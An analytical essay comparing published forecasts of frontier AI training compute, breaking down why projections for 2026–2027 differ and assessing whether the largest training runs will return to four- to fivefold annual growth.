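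| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (planned) |
| Largest public model, late 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Largest public model, early 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |

Dean expected the leading company to have 9 percent of the world's stock of chips in late 2025, and OpenAI had 8.6 percent. He expected the total stock to roughly double in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, in line with the 10 GW Dean projected for the leading company by December 2027.

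The runs fell short mainly because OpenAI used fewer of its chips for one model. GPT-6 Astra was about the size of Agent-0 but came out when the scenario's Agent-1 had been public for months. It used the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s, compared with 648,000 for Agent-1, which alone makes the run 2.6 times smaller. Its training also probably took about four months, compared with eight for Agent-1. Together, these two differences account for nearly all of the gap. The comparison could overstate the gap somewhat, because Agent-1's total includes RL and the estimate for Astra may not.

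In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario and estimated that quantitative progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Seven of the 15 predictions it graded concerned compute, and it judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that no company had trained a model with more compute than GPT-4.5. Public estimates put Grok 4 level with the top of the range for GPT-4.5, so the project missed a modest increase at most.

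They also expected growth in training compute and the research workforce to slow. At 65 percent of the original pace, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for the slower growth, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the writers had dropped older predictions, including those about compute in late 2025, so the shortfall in the largest run no longer affects the score. They still considered 12 percent a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, though they said they didn't have a good sense of the real figure.

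The group's updated forecast now also simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, because a better algorithm doesn't help until the company has trained an AI model with it. This change makes the projected takeoff somewhat slower. The group added that treating training compute as a single number that determines a model's abilities seemed "increasingly fraught."

The projections in the *Compute Forecast* of Europe 2031, a later scenario, draw heavily on Dean's figures, so agreement between the two forecasts is not independent evidence.

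### GATE and the case for AGI by 2030

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, converts investment in AI into "effective compute," which counts better algorithms as if they were additional operations. The model divides this compute between training AI systems and running them, then estimates how many tasks those systems automate. Users can enter any path of investment, so GATE doesn't give a single forecast of the largest run.

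The model can also calculate how much investment would be best for the economy, which came to $25 trillion right away. At Dean's 2025 cost of $25,000 each, that would buy a billion H100-equivalents, about 50 times the number sold worldwide through 2025. Epoch AI's own staff called this result dubious. It is better read as a measure of how valuable automation is in the model than as a buildout that chip factories could supply.

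In *The case for AGI by 2030*, Benjamin Todd expected the main drivers of progress to continue until 2028, but argued that investment in compute and research couldn't keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030. Either AI would become capable enough by then to speed up its own development, or progress would probably slow.

Todd wrote that companies were building clusters that could train a "GPT-6-sized" model in 2028. A reader objected that if each generation used 100 times more compute, GPT-6 would need 2×10^29 FLOP and a cluster costing about $360 billion. Todd replied that he meant effective compute, which he assumed grew 500-fold per generation, and estimated that the run would cost $6 billion. At $2 per H100-equivalent-hour and 35 percent utilization, that would buy about 4×10^27 FLOP, or more if chips get cheaper by 2028, so his projection of raw compute was modest. GPT-6 came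 out in 2026 with only about 45 times GPT-4's compute, so a model's name doesn't reliably indicate how much compute was used to train it.

### Forecasts in which compute growth slows

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data center takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. The delays accumulate because investors prefer to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030.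 With the delays, the projected date moved to about 2035.

The argument was about a company's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI thought training compute could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies used a larger share of their chips for training.

The predicted slowdown hasn't yet appeared in spending. OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 is about three times what it spent on cloud computing in 2025, which was 2.4 times the 2024 figure. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have given Astra a larger share of its chips than its largest run got in 2024. The evidence on construction is mixed. Delays at Abilene and Fairwater are consistent with the predicted slowdown, but Epoch AI now projects more than 1.6 GW at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, having previously expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030.

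*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, where length is how long the task takes a person. The evaluation group METR had found that the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

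In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve only through compute spent on experiments. Time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute had both grown at steady rates. Under these assumptions, it follows that:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of R&D compute

Here c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, time horizon also grows half as fast. As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, but leveled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers didn't consider this decisive because they had compared only two families.

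The analysis then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which stay near the old trend until about 2028 and grow more slowly afterward. On the old trend, AI agents would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

This forecast is very close to AI 2027 on how fast the leading company's total compute grows through 2027, but the two differ on what AI systems doing research can achieve with that compute. Whitfill and colleagues leave research labor out of their main model, so it can't produce a takeoff driven by software alone. They found that adding human labor changes the result only slightly, but they didn't model a sudden abundance of AI labor. In Dean's forecast, experiment compute at the end of 2027 is about 22 times its 2026 average, and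 AI systems doing research use it to make algorithms improve 2,000 times as fast as they would without AI.

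## Which assumptions produce the spread between projections

OpenAI's Abilene campus is a convenient base case because outsiders know more about its chips than about those at most other sites. Epoch AI puts the full campus at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If OpenAI used every GPU there for one run of 116 days at 35 percent utilization, the run would take 3.5×10^27 FLOP. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

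| Assumption | Low value | High value | Size of the run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the site | 1.3 times smaller | 1.3 times larger | 2.7×10^27 to 4.6×10^27 | 1.7 |
| Opening date | Six months late | On time | 1.9×10^27 to 3.5×10^27 | 1.8 |
| Precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | 3.5×10^27 to 7.0×10^27 | 2 |
| Utilization | 30 percent | 40 percent | 3.0×10^27 to 4.0×10^27 | 1.3 |
| Length of the run | 3 months | 9 months | 2.7×10^27 to 8.2×10^27 | 3 |
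| Share of the site | A quarter | All of it | 0.9×10^27 to 3.5×10^27 | 4 |
| Number of sites | Abilene alone | Abilene and two others | 3.5×10^27 to 7.6×10^27 | 2.2 |
| Stages counted | Pretraining | Pretraining and RL | 1.2×10^27 to 3.5×10^27 | 3 |

The largest ratios between projections come from three assumptions: the share of the site used for the run, the length of the run and the counting rule. None of these can be determined from satellite images.

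A quarter of the site is about what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The two other sites are Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Epoch AI's June data list them at 740,000 and 450,000 H100-equivalents, with both OpenAI and Microsoft as users. OpenAI may have only part of either campus, so 2.2 is generous for these three sites. The last row assumes that RL takes twice as many operations as pretraining, the top of the range Epoch AI considered for GPT-5. It leaves out the training of any teacher model, and including that could make the ratio much larger.

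### Errors in capacity and dates

For record-holding sites, Epoch AI gives a margin of a factor of 1.3 in either direction, so the top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom. For other sites the factor is 1.5, so the top is 2.3 times the bottom.

Recent revisions have been about this large. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the final capacity of Meta's Prometheus from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million in April 2026, after an industry expert told the researchers that six of the buildings they had counted didn't belong in the total. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's dashboard gave 1.5 million in early November, while another of its pages implied about 1.2 million.

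The error for Abilene itself is probably smaller, because Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and the developer, Crusoe, disclosed the number of chips.

A delay matters because the largest sites keep growing. If they grow 3.3-fold a year, a three-month delay makes a difference of a factor of 3.3^(3/12) = 1.35, and a six-month delay a factor of 3.3^(6/12) = 1.8. Those are averages for the record, though, and a single campus grows in steps. Until April, Epoch AI expected Abilene's last two buildings to open in July 2026. On July 28 only four of the eight buildings were running, so a run that started then would have had half the expected GPUs. Epoch AI had pushed back the expected opening of the last two buildings by four months, for which the growth trend gives a factor of only 1.5 rather than 2.

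A delay can also leave a projection for the full year unchanged. If Abilene's last buildings didn't open until May 2027, a 116-day run on the whole campus could still finish that year at full size. The same delay would rule out such a run in a projection for the first half of 2027.

### Why the ratios don't multiply

The product of the eight ratios is about 600. Most published figures for 2026 and 2027 are within about a factor of ten of each other, so multiplying the ratios greatly exaggerates the uncertainty.

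Companies trade the length of a run against its share of the site, so these two assumptions together produce less spread than their separate ranges suggest. The chip time a run uses is the product of the two. Nine months on a quarter of Abilene would take 2.25 campus-months and produce 2.0×10^27 FLOP, while three months on the whole campus would take 3 campus-months and produce 2.7×10^27. These plans differ by a factor of 1.3, although the ratios for length and share multiply to 12. Two plans would differ by the full 12 only if one used a quarter of the campus for three months and the other used all of it for nine, leaving no capacity at OpenAI's largest campus for other work. For comparison, Astra's pretraining probably took about one campus-month.

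The number of sites and the share of each site used are also linked, since a company that needs only a quarter of Abilene has no reason to connect it to Atlanta. It is simpler to combine them into one assumption about how much capacity a company will choose to use, from a quarter of a site to about two sites.

Precision and utilization are also linked. In practice, 8-bit training is only about 1.6 times as fast as 16-bit training, rather than twice as fast, so the base case with 8-bit numbers would be 5.6×10^27 FLOP instead of 7.0×10^27.

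Even errors that have nothing to do with each other rarely all point the same way. Suppose that capacity is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 either way, a three-month error in the date adds a factor of 1.35, and utilization adds 1.15. Multiplying them gives 2.0 either way. If the errors are independent and all three margins are 80 percent ranges, the usual method is to add the squares of their logarithms:

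√(0.26² + 0.30² + 0.14²) = 0.42, and e^0.42 ≈ 1.5

For a well-studied site, uncertainty about the hardware and how well it runs can raise or lower a projection by a factor of about 1.5. That is small compared with the ninefold difference between assuming a run uses one campus-month and assuming it uses nine.

### Accounting for a tenfold gap

Nesov's forecast for the models of 2026 and Lee's figure for Microsoft's Wisconsin site at the end of 2027 differ by a factor of about 11. The table breaks both into their factors and adds the capacity that the *AI 2027* scenario gives its fictional company, OpenBrain, in late 2025. Lee gave only the number of GPT-4-size runs per month, so the chip count and utilization in Lee's column are inferred from Lee's figure for Atlanta.

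| | Nesov, models of 2026 | Lee, end of 2027 | *AI 2027*, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run (H100-equivalents) | 200,000 | 3.6 million | 2.5 million |
| Peak speed per H100-equivalent (FLOP/s) | 2×10^15 (8-bit) | 10^15 (16-bit) | 10^15 (16-bit) |
| Utilization | 40 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| Length | 3 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.3×10^27 | 1.4×10^28 | 10^28 |

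Nesov's and Lee's projections differ by a factor of 18 in the number of chips, 0.5 in precision and 1.25 in utilization. These factors multiply to about 11, which accounts for the whole gap between the two projections.

Most of the 18-fold difference between Lee's and Nesov's projections comes from their dates. Nesov assumes that 2026 models are trained on chips that were running at the end of 2025, when the largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Lee expected the largest site to be 7.7 times that size two years later. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from Lee counting a whole site, while Nesov's 200,000 chips would fill less than half of 2025's largest site.

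The gap nearly disappears when both figures refer to the same hardware. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the chips of late 2027 train the models of 2028, for which Nesov forecasts 2×10^28 FLOP, more than Lee's ceiling. With 16-bit numbers, Nesov's forecast would be about 10^28 FLOP, and Lee's figure would be 1.4 times as large, mainly because it assumes higher utilization. Nesov was therefore not far more pessimistic about data centers than Lee, despite the gap between their totals.

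The gap between Nesov and *AI 2027* is slightly smaller, at almost eight times, but it reflects a real disagreement because both start from a leading company's chips at the end of 2025. The ratios between the two projections are 12.5 for the number of chips in the run, 0.5 for precision, 0.75 for utilization and 1.67 for the length of the run, which multiply to 7.8.

The factor of 12.5 combines a difference in fleet size with a difference in the share of the fleet used for training. Nesov assumes a company has 1 to 2 GW in total and uses 300 MW for pretraining. At the midpoint, if all its chips were H100s, the company would have about a million and use a fifth of them. OpenBrain has 2.5 times as many chips and uses five times as large a share. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI, 1.74 million H100-equivalents, falls between the two fleet sizes. Astra used about 15 percent of that fleet,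 which supports Nesov's assumption about the share. The OpenBrain scenario's figure for its next model, 4×10^27 FLOP, is only about three times Nesov's forecast.

Both comparisons understate the disagreement because Nesov counts 8-bit operations while the others count 16-bit ones. He expects developers to use 8-bit numbers for even the largest models because Rubin is much faster with them. At 16 bits, his total for 2026 would have been about 6.5×10^26 FLOP, and the gaps would have been 22-fold and 15-fold.

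### What companies would have to disclose

Some disagreements between analysts are about facts, such as how many chips a site has or when those chips started working. For example, Cleanview and Epoch AI disagree about whether Abilene's third and fourth buildings were running by June 2026. A dated count of working chips, by type, would settle nearly all such disagreements. Oracle's September statement to investors nearly provided one for Abilene, but it gave no date for the last two buildings.

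Companies would also need to say who rents each site and how much of it they rent. At Colossus 2, the rental contracts matter more for the next Grok model than a 30 percent error in the chip count. Analysts can only correct estimates for sites that someone has found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller sites.

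Utilization is also a matter of fact, but outsiders can't observe it. They would need the developer to publish average utilization over the whole run, including restarts, and the numerical precision used.

A company chooses what share of its chips to use for a training run, how long the run lasts and how many sites it uses. More information about construction can't settle these choices, and the company may not have made them yet. Statements about how many chips will be available are easily mistaken for statements about how many will train one model. For example, Jensen Huang said that 400,000 GPUs would come online next, but he didn't say that OpenAI would use them all for one model. He was replying to a post about Abilene by Crusoe's chief executive, according to The Next Web (2026), so he very likely meant the finished campus.

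For a completed run, knowing how many chips the developer used and for how many days would be enough to identify the choice. OpenAI has given the approximate number of GPUs for Astra's pretraining but not the number of days. It has published neither for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's estimates for that run still span a factor of 2.5 in chips and 1.8 in days. If OpenAI disclosed only the run's length, more than half of the 4.6-fold spread would remain.

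For future runs, the most useful disclosure would be the same two numbers for each of a company's last several models, along with the size of its fleet at the time. Analysts could then use the company's own record instead of a guess of 5 to 50 percent. That record might not hold for later runs, because the company could change its mind or a government could override it. Berg and Ho's figure for 2027 is far above the others because they assume a national project, so a better count of today's chips would not close the gap.

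Differences over precision and counting are matters of definition, so analysts can remove many of them without new information. A reader can convert a projection from one definition to another if it comes with its precision, its utilization at that precision and the stages it includes. Developers could help by reporting operations separately for pretraining, RL and data generation, with the precision of each.

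The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a question about a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The best estimate for Astra is just under that threshold, so the answer could depend on whether the estimate includes RL.

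## Whether the projected runs restore growth of four to five times a year

The largest training run so far, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used about 10^27 FLOP. The clusters planned for 2027 are large enough for the record to grow four- to fivefold a year again from that level. They are probably not large enough to bring runs to the size they would have reached if growth had never slowed after GPT-4. That is much harder, because companies would also have to make up for the growth they missed.

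### Required run sizes

The old line starts from GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP in March 2023. The end of 2026 is 3.8 years later, so fourfold growth gives:

2.1×10^25 × 4^3.8 = 4.1×10^27 FLOP

Fivefold annual growth gives 9.5×10^27, or roughly 10^28. The table also covers other dates and shows how large runs would need to be to restore only the growth rate, starting from Astra.

| Date | Old line, 4x a year | Old line, 5x a year | From Astra, 4x a year | From Astra, 5x a year |
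|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 2.7×10^27 | 5.9×10^27 | 1.0×10^27 | 1.0×10^27 |
| End of 2026 | 4.1×10^27 | 9.5×10^27 | 1.6×10^27 | 1.7×10^27 |
| Mid-2027 | 8.1×10^27 | 2.1×10^28 | 3.1×10^27 | 3.7×10^27 |
| End of 2027 | 1.6×10^28 | 4.8×10^28 | 6.3×10^27 | 8.4×10^27 |

Astra used a little over a third of the compute implied by fourfold annual growth and about a sixth of the compute implied by fivefold growth. A run of its size would have appeared around the end of 2025 with fourfold growth, or in August 2025 with fivefold growth, so Astra was 8 to 13 months behind these trends. To return to the fourfold trend by the end of 2027, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow 16-fold in 16 months, or about eightfold a year. Returning to the fivefold trend by then would take growth of about 18-fold a year.

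GPT-4 is a fair starting point for extrapolation because both figures extrapolated from it fall within the range extrapolated from GPT-3. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four times a year gives 2.8×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, and growth of five times a year gives 1.2×10^28 FLOP.

Several of the 2025 projections were below the old fourfold line. That line crosses 10^28 FLOP in August 2027, but Epoch AI's median scenario had the first run above that size in 2028. The ceiling of 1.4×10^28 FLOP implied by Lee's figure for the end of 2027 is also slightly below the line, and it depended on a Microsoft campus that is now running late. Berg and Ho described a national project of 1.2×10^29 FLOP as around two years ahead of schedule. Removing two years of four- to fivefold growth implies a schedule of 5×10^27 to 7.5×10^27 FLOP for the end of 2027, less than half of what the line requires. Analysts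 who write about a return to "the trend" may therefore mean very different run sizes.

### Growth since GPT-4

The growth rate up to Astra depends heavily on which earlier model it is measured from. The last column uses the range that OpenAI's hardware allows for Astra, about 7×10^26 to 1.8×10^27 FLOP.

| Starting model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Annual growth to Astra at 10^27 | Range |
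|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3×10^23 | 3.6x | 3.4x to 4.0x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 3.0x | 2.7x to 3.6x |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.3×10^26 | 2.6x | 2.1x to 3.9x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 1.8x | 1.3x to 3.0x |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5×10^25 | 16x | 12x to 28x |

Measuring growth from GPT-5 gives an enormous rate because OpenAI deliberately made that model small. GPT-5 never held the compute record, so the rate is a poor measure of growth in the largest runs. Measuring from Grok 4 gives a low rate, partly because the record grows in jumps. Grok 3 used nine times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced 14 months earlier, and the record then barely rose for a year and a half. A rate measured from either Grok model leaves out that jump because it starts right after it.

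Errors in the estimates also matter more over short periods, which makes the comparison with GPT-4 much more informative than the one with Grok 4. If both estimates in a comparison could be off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. Over the three and a half years since GPT-4, this makes the annual growth rate uncertain by a factor of 1.3, so growth could be between 2.3-fold and fourfold per year. Over the 14 months since Grok 4, the rate is uncertain by a factor of 2.3 and could be anything from a decline of a fifth per year to 4.2-fold growth.

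Dating runs by when training ended lowers the growth rate a little. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites a post shared by OpenAI's president that gives August 8, 2022 as the date GPT-4 finished training. If Astra finished pretraining around June 2026, growth between the two models was 2.7-fold a year.

Epoch AI's fivefold trend doesn't yet include Astra, and a trend fitted to six years of data responds slowly to a recent change. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025, the period in question.

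### Anthropic's and Google's models of 2026

By early December 2026, Anthropic had disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the figure to the company's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, says Anthropic clarified that the figure includes RL. 10^26 FLOP is about a tenth of Astra's compute, and the trend line for fourfold annual growth passed that level in spring 2024.

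In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a remark that Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4×10^25 FLOP. If that is right, most of the 2026 models used at most three times as much.

The disclosure covers most of the models, not all of them. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that it leaves room for larger runs behind Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably behind Opus 5.5. He also revised his guesses for the Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, and now thinks 450 billion and 60 are more likely. The standard rule for pretraining gives:

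6 × 6.5×10^11 × 7.8×10^13 = 3.0×10^26 FLOP

6 × 4.5×10^11 × 2.7×10^13 = 7.3×10^25 FLOP

The new total is under Anthropic's limit, but Nesov chose the inputs with that limit in mind, so the agreement doesn't confirm them.

Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is about 3×10^26 FLOP, and he earlier put Mythos 5 at 1.3×10^27. Some people have tried to infer the size of Mythos from its price of $25 per million input tokens, but a comment under *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions* shows why this doesn't work. Processing a million tokens with a trillion active parameters takes 2×10^18 operations, or about $0.65 of time on a Blackwell chip. Allowing for profit and less efficient serving, the commenter gets a price of $2.60. The price for a model ten times as large would roughly match what Anthropic charges. But at 60 tokens per parameter, pretraining that model would take 3.6×10^28 FLOP, 36 times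 Astra's total, so a high profit margin is a far better explanation. With a trillion active parameters, pretraining would take 3.6×10^26 FLOP, close to Nesov's guess for Fable.

Anthropic also has a larger pretraining run that it has delayed to January 2027. Nesov guesses that it will use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. He had expected a leading model of 2027 to use 6×10^27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, which on Blackwell chips would be equivalent to 3×10^27 at 16 bits, so his new figure is about half the old one. A run of 1.5×10^27 FLOP would exceed Astra's estimated total, but if Anthropic released the model in mid-2027, training compute would have grown only 1.6-fold a year since Astra.

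No analyst appears to have published a compute estimate for Google's 2026 models. The best available guide is Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips, which was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. A 116-day run on 15 percent of those chips, at 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, would use 8×10^26 FLOP, or 5×10^26 to 1.3×10^27 given the uncertainty about the fleet. Google could therefore have matched Astra without any outsider knowing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than DeepMind's entire fleet at the end of 2025, although some will go to Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic.

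OpenAI's rumored "Doug" would change the record if it exists as a separate model. Wallstreetcn repeats a claim that OpenAI is probably training it on Nvidia's Rubin chips, but that is hard to reconcile with how few of those chips were available in the summer. A large run on older chips was possible, since the four buildings operating at Abilene from late May could have performed 1.8×10^27 FLOP by September. That is slightly more than is needed by the end of 2026 to return to the old growth rate.

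### Room to grow at the largest sites

Over several years, growth in the record run is the product of growth in the largest site, the share of it that one run uses, the length of runs, and the speed that developers get from each chip. The largest site has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If runs stop getting longer and the share and speed stay constant, the record will also grow 3.3-fold a year. For the record to grow fourfold a year, those other three factors together would have to contribute a further 1.2-fold increase each year. Fivefold growth would require 1.5-fold.

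Developers can make up the difference for a while. For example, Astra's GPUs were equivalent to about half of the largest site at the end of 2025, so a run that filled that site would be 1.9 times as large. The table shows how long each change of this kind could make up the difference.

| Change | Gain | Years of 4x growth | Years of 5x growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the largest site instead of half of it | 1.9x | 3.3 | 1.5 |
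| Link two sites of equal size | 2x | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | 1.6x | 2.4 | 1.1 |

A developer can make each change only once. Some developers may already have moved to 8-bit numbers, and linking sites adds failures and delays that reduce the gain. Growth of five times a year would use up the gains from all three changes in a little over four years. Growth in the largest site is also uncertain, with an interval of 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year. If it grows 5.1-fold a year, developers would need none of these changes, but if it grows 2.3-fold, they would need a further gain of at least 1.7-fold every year.

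Runs may also still be getting longer, since Astra's training probably took less than half of the nine months that Epoch AI considers the useful limit.

Companies should have more than enough compute in 2027 to restore growth of four to five times a year. If OpenAI did a 116-day run on the whole Abilene campus (3.5×10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers) and released the model in June 2027, the record would have grown 5.3-fold a year since Astra.

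The same run would still use only about half the compute implied by the old trend of fourfold annual growth. Even training for 8.6 months on all of Abilene with 8-bit numbers would give 1.3×10^28 FLOP, short of the 1.6×10^28 needed by the end of the year. Colossus 2 could in theory reach that level. If SpaceXAI completes its expansion in February 2027 and trains one model on the entire site for 8.6 months, the total would be 2.3×10^28 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. This seems very unlikely, because SpaceXAI would have to take back the chips it rents to Anthropic and would have about two months left for testing and release.

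The bigger sites due in late 2027 don't close the gap quickly. A 116-day run starting in November on all 3.5 million H100-equivalents at QTS Cedar Rapids would reach about 1.9×10^28 FLOP with 8-bit numbers by March 2028. Growth of four times a year would require 2.1×10^28 FLOP by then.

### A delayed return

One interpretation is that the slowdown was temporary and that runs will grow at the old rate again as the new sites fill up. Epoch AI predicted in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI would return to larger runs, and Astra is consistent with that. Astra also counts against the claim that scaling was dead, which Transformer found in headlines from late 2024.

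The growth of companies' chip fleets is a stronger argument. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, and that each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance every year. Together, these rates mean that the computing power OpenAI can buy grows roughly 4.5-fold a year. If OpenAI keeps giving its largest training run 15 percent of its chips for about four months, the compute used in that run will grow as fast as the fleet.

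Under those assumptions, a successor released in September 2027 would use about 4×10^27 FLOP. The record would then grow fourfold a year but stay at a little over a third of the level on the fourfold trend line. This shortfall may not matter much for longer forecasts, because growth of 3.4-fold a year from Astra is enough to reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the size that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* describes as feasible by that date.

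### A lasting slowdown

The opposing argument starts with the world's supply of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's total for a time by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies together start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, fourfold annual growth would require the industry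 to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. This is a good reason to expect slower growth around the end of the decade, but it hardly restricts a run in 2027.

Companies may also choose smaller runs than their chips allow. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, ahead of Astra's 169. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with additional training. If he is right about both models, Anthropic may have overtaken Astra with much less compute. He also estimates that new methods available in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective, so a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would now need only 10^26 FLOP.

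Training runs can keep growing even as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Algorithms improved quickly throughout the years of fivefold growth, and companies still used more compute to train better models. Better algorithms also improve the results of large runs. But a company short of chips can now stay competitive without a record-size run, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will delay training for reasons other than hardware.

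Growth seems somewhat more likely than not to return to four to five times a year in 2027, because only one company needs to be willing to use most of a finished campus for a single run. A run of 3×10^27 to 4×10^27 FLOP by the middle of the year would be enough. If the largest run released by the end of 2027 is Anthropic's, at Nesov's figure of 1.5×10^27 FLOP, growth since GPT-4 will have averaged 2.4 times a year, and the slowdown will be hard to explain as a delay.
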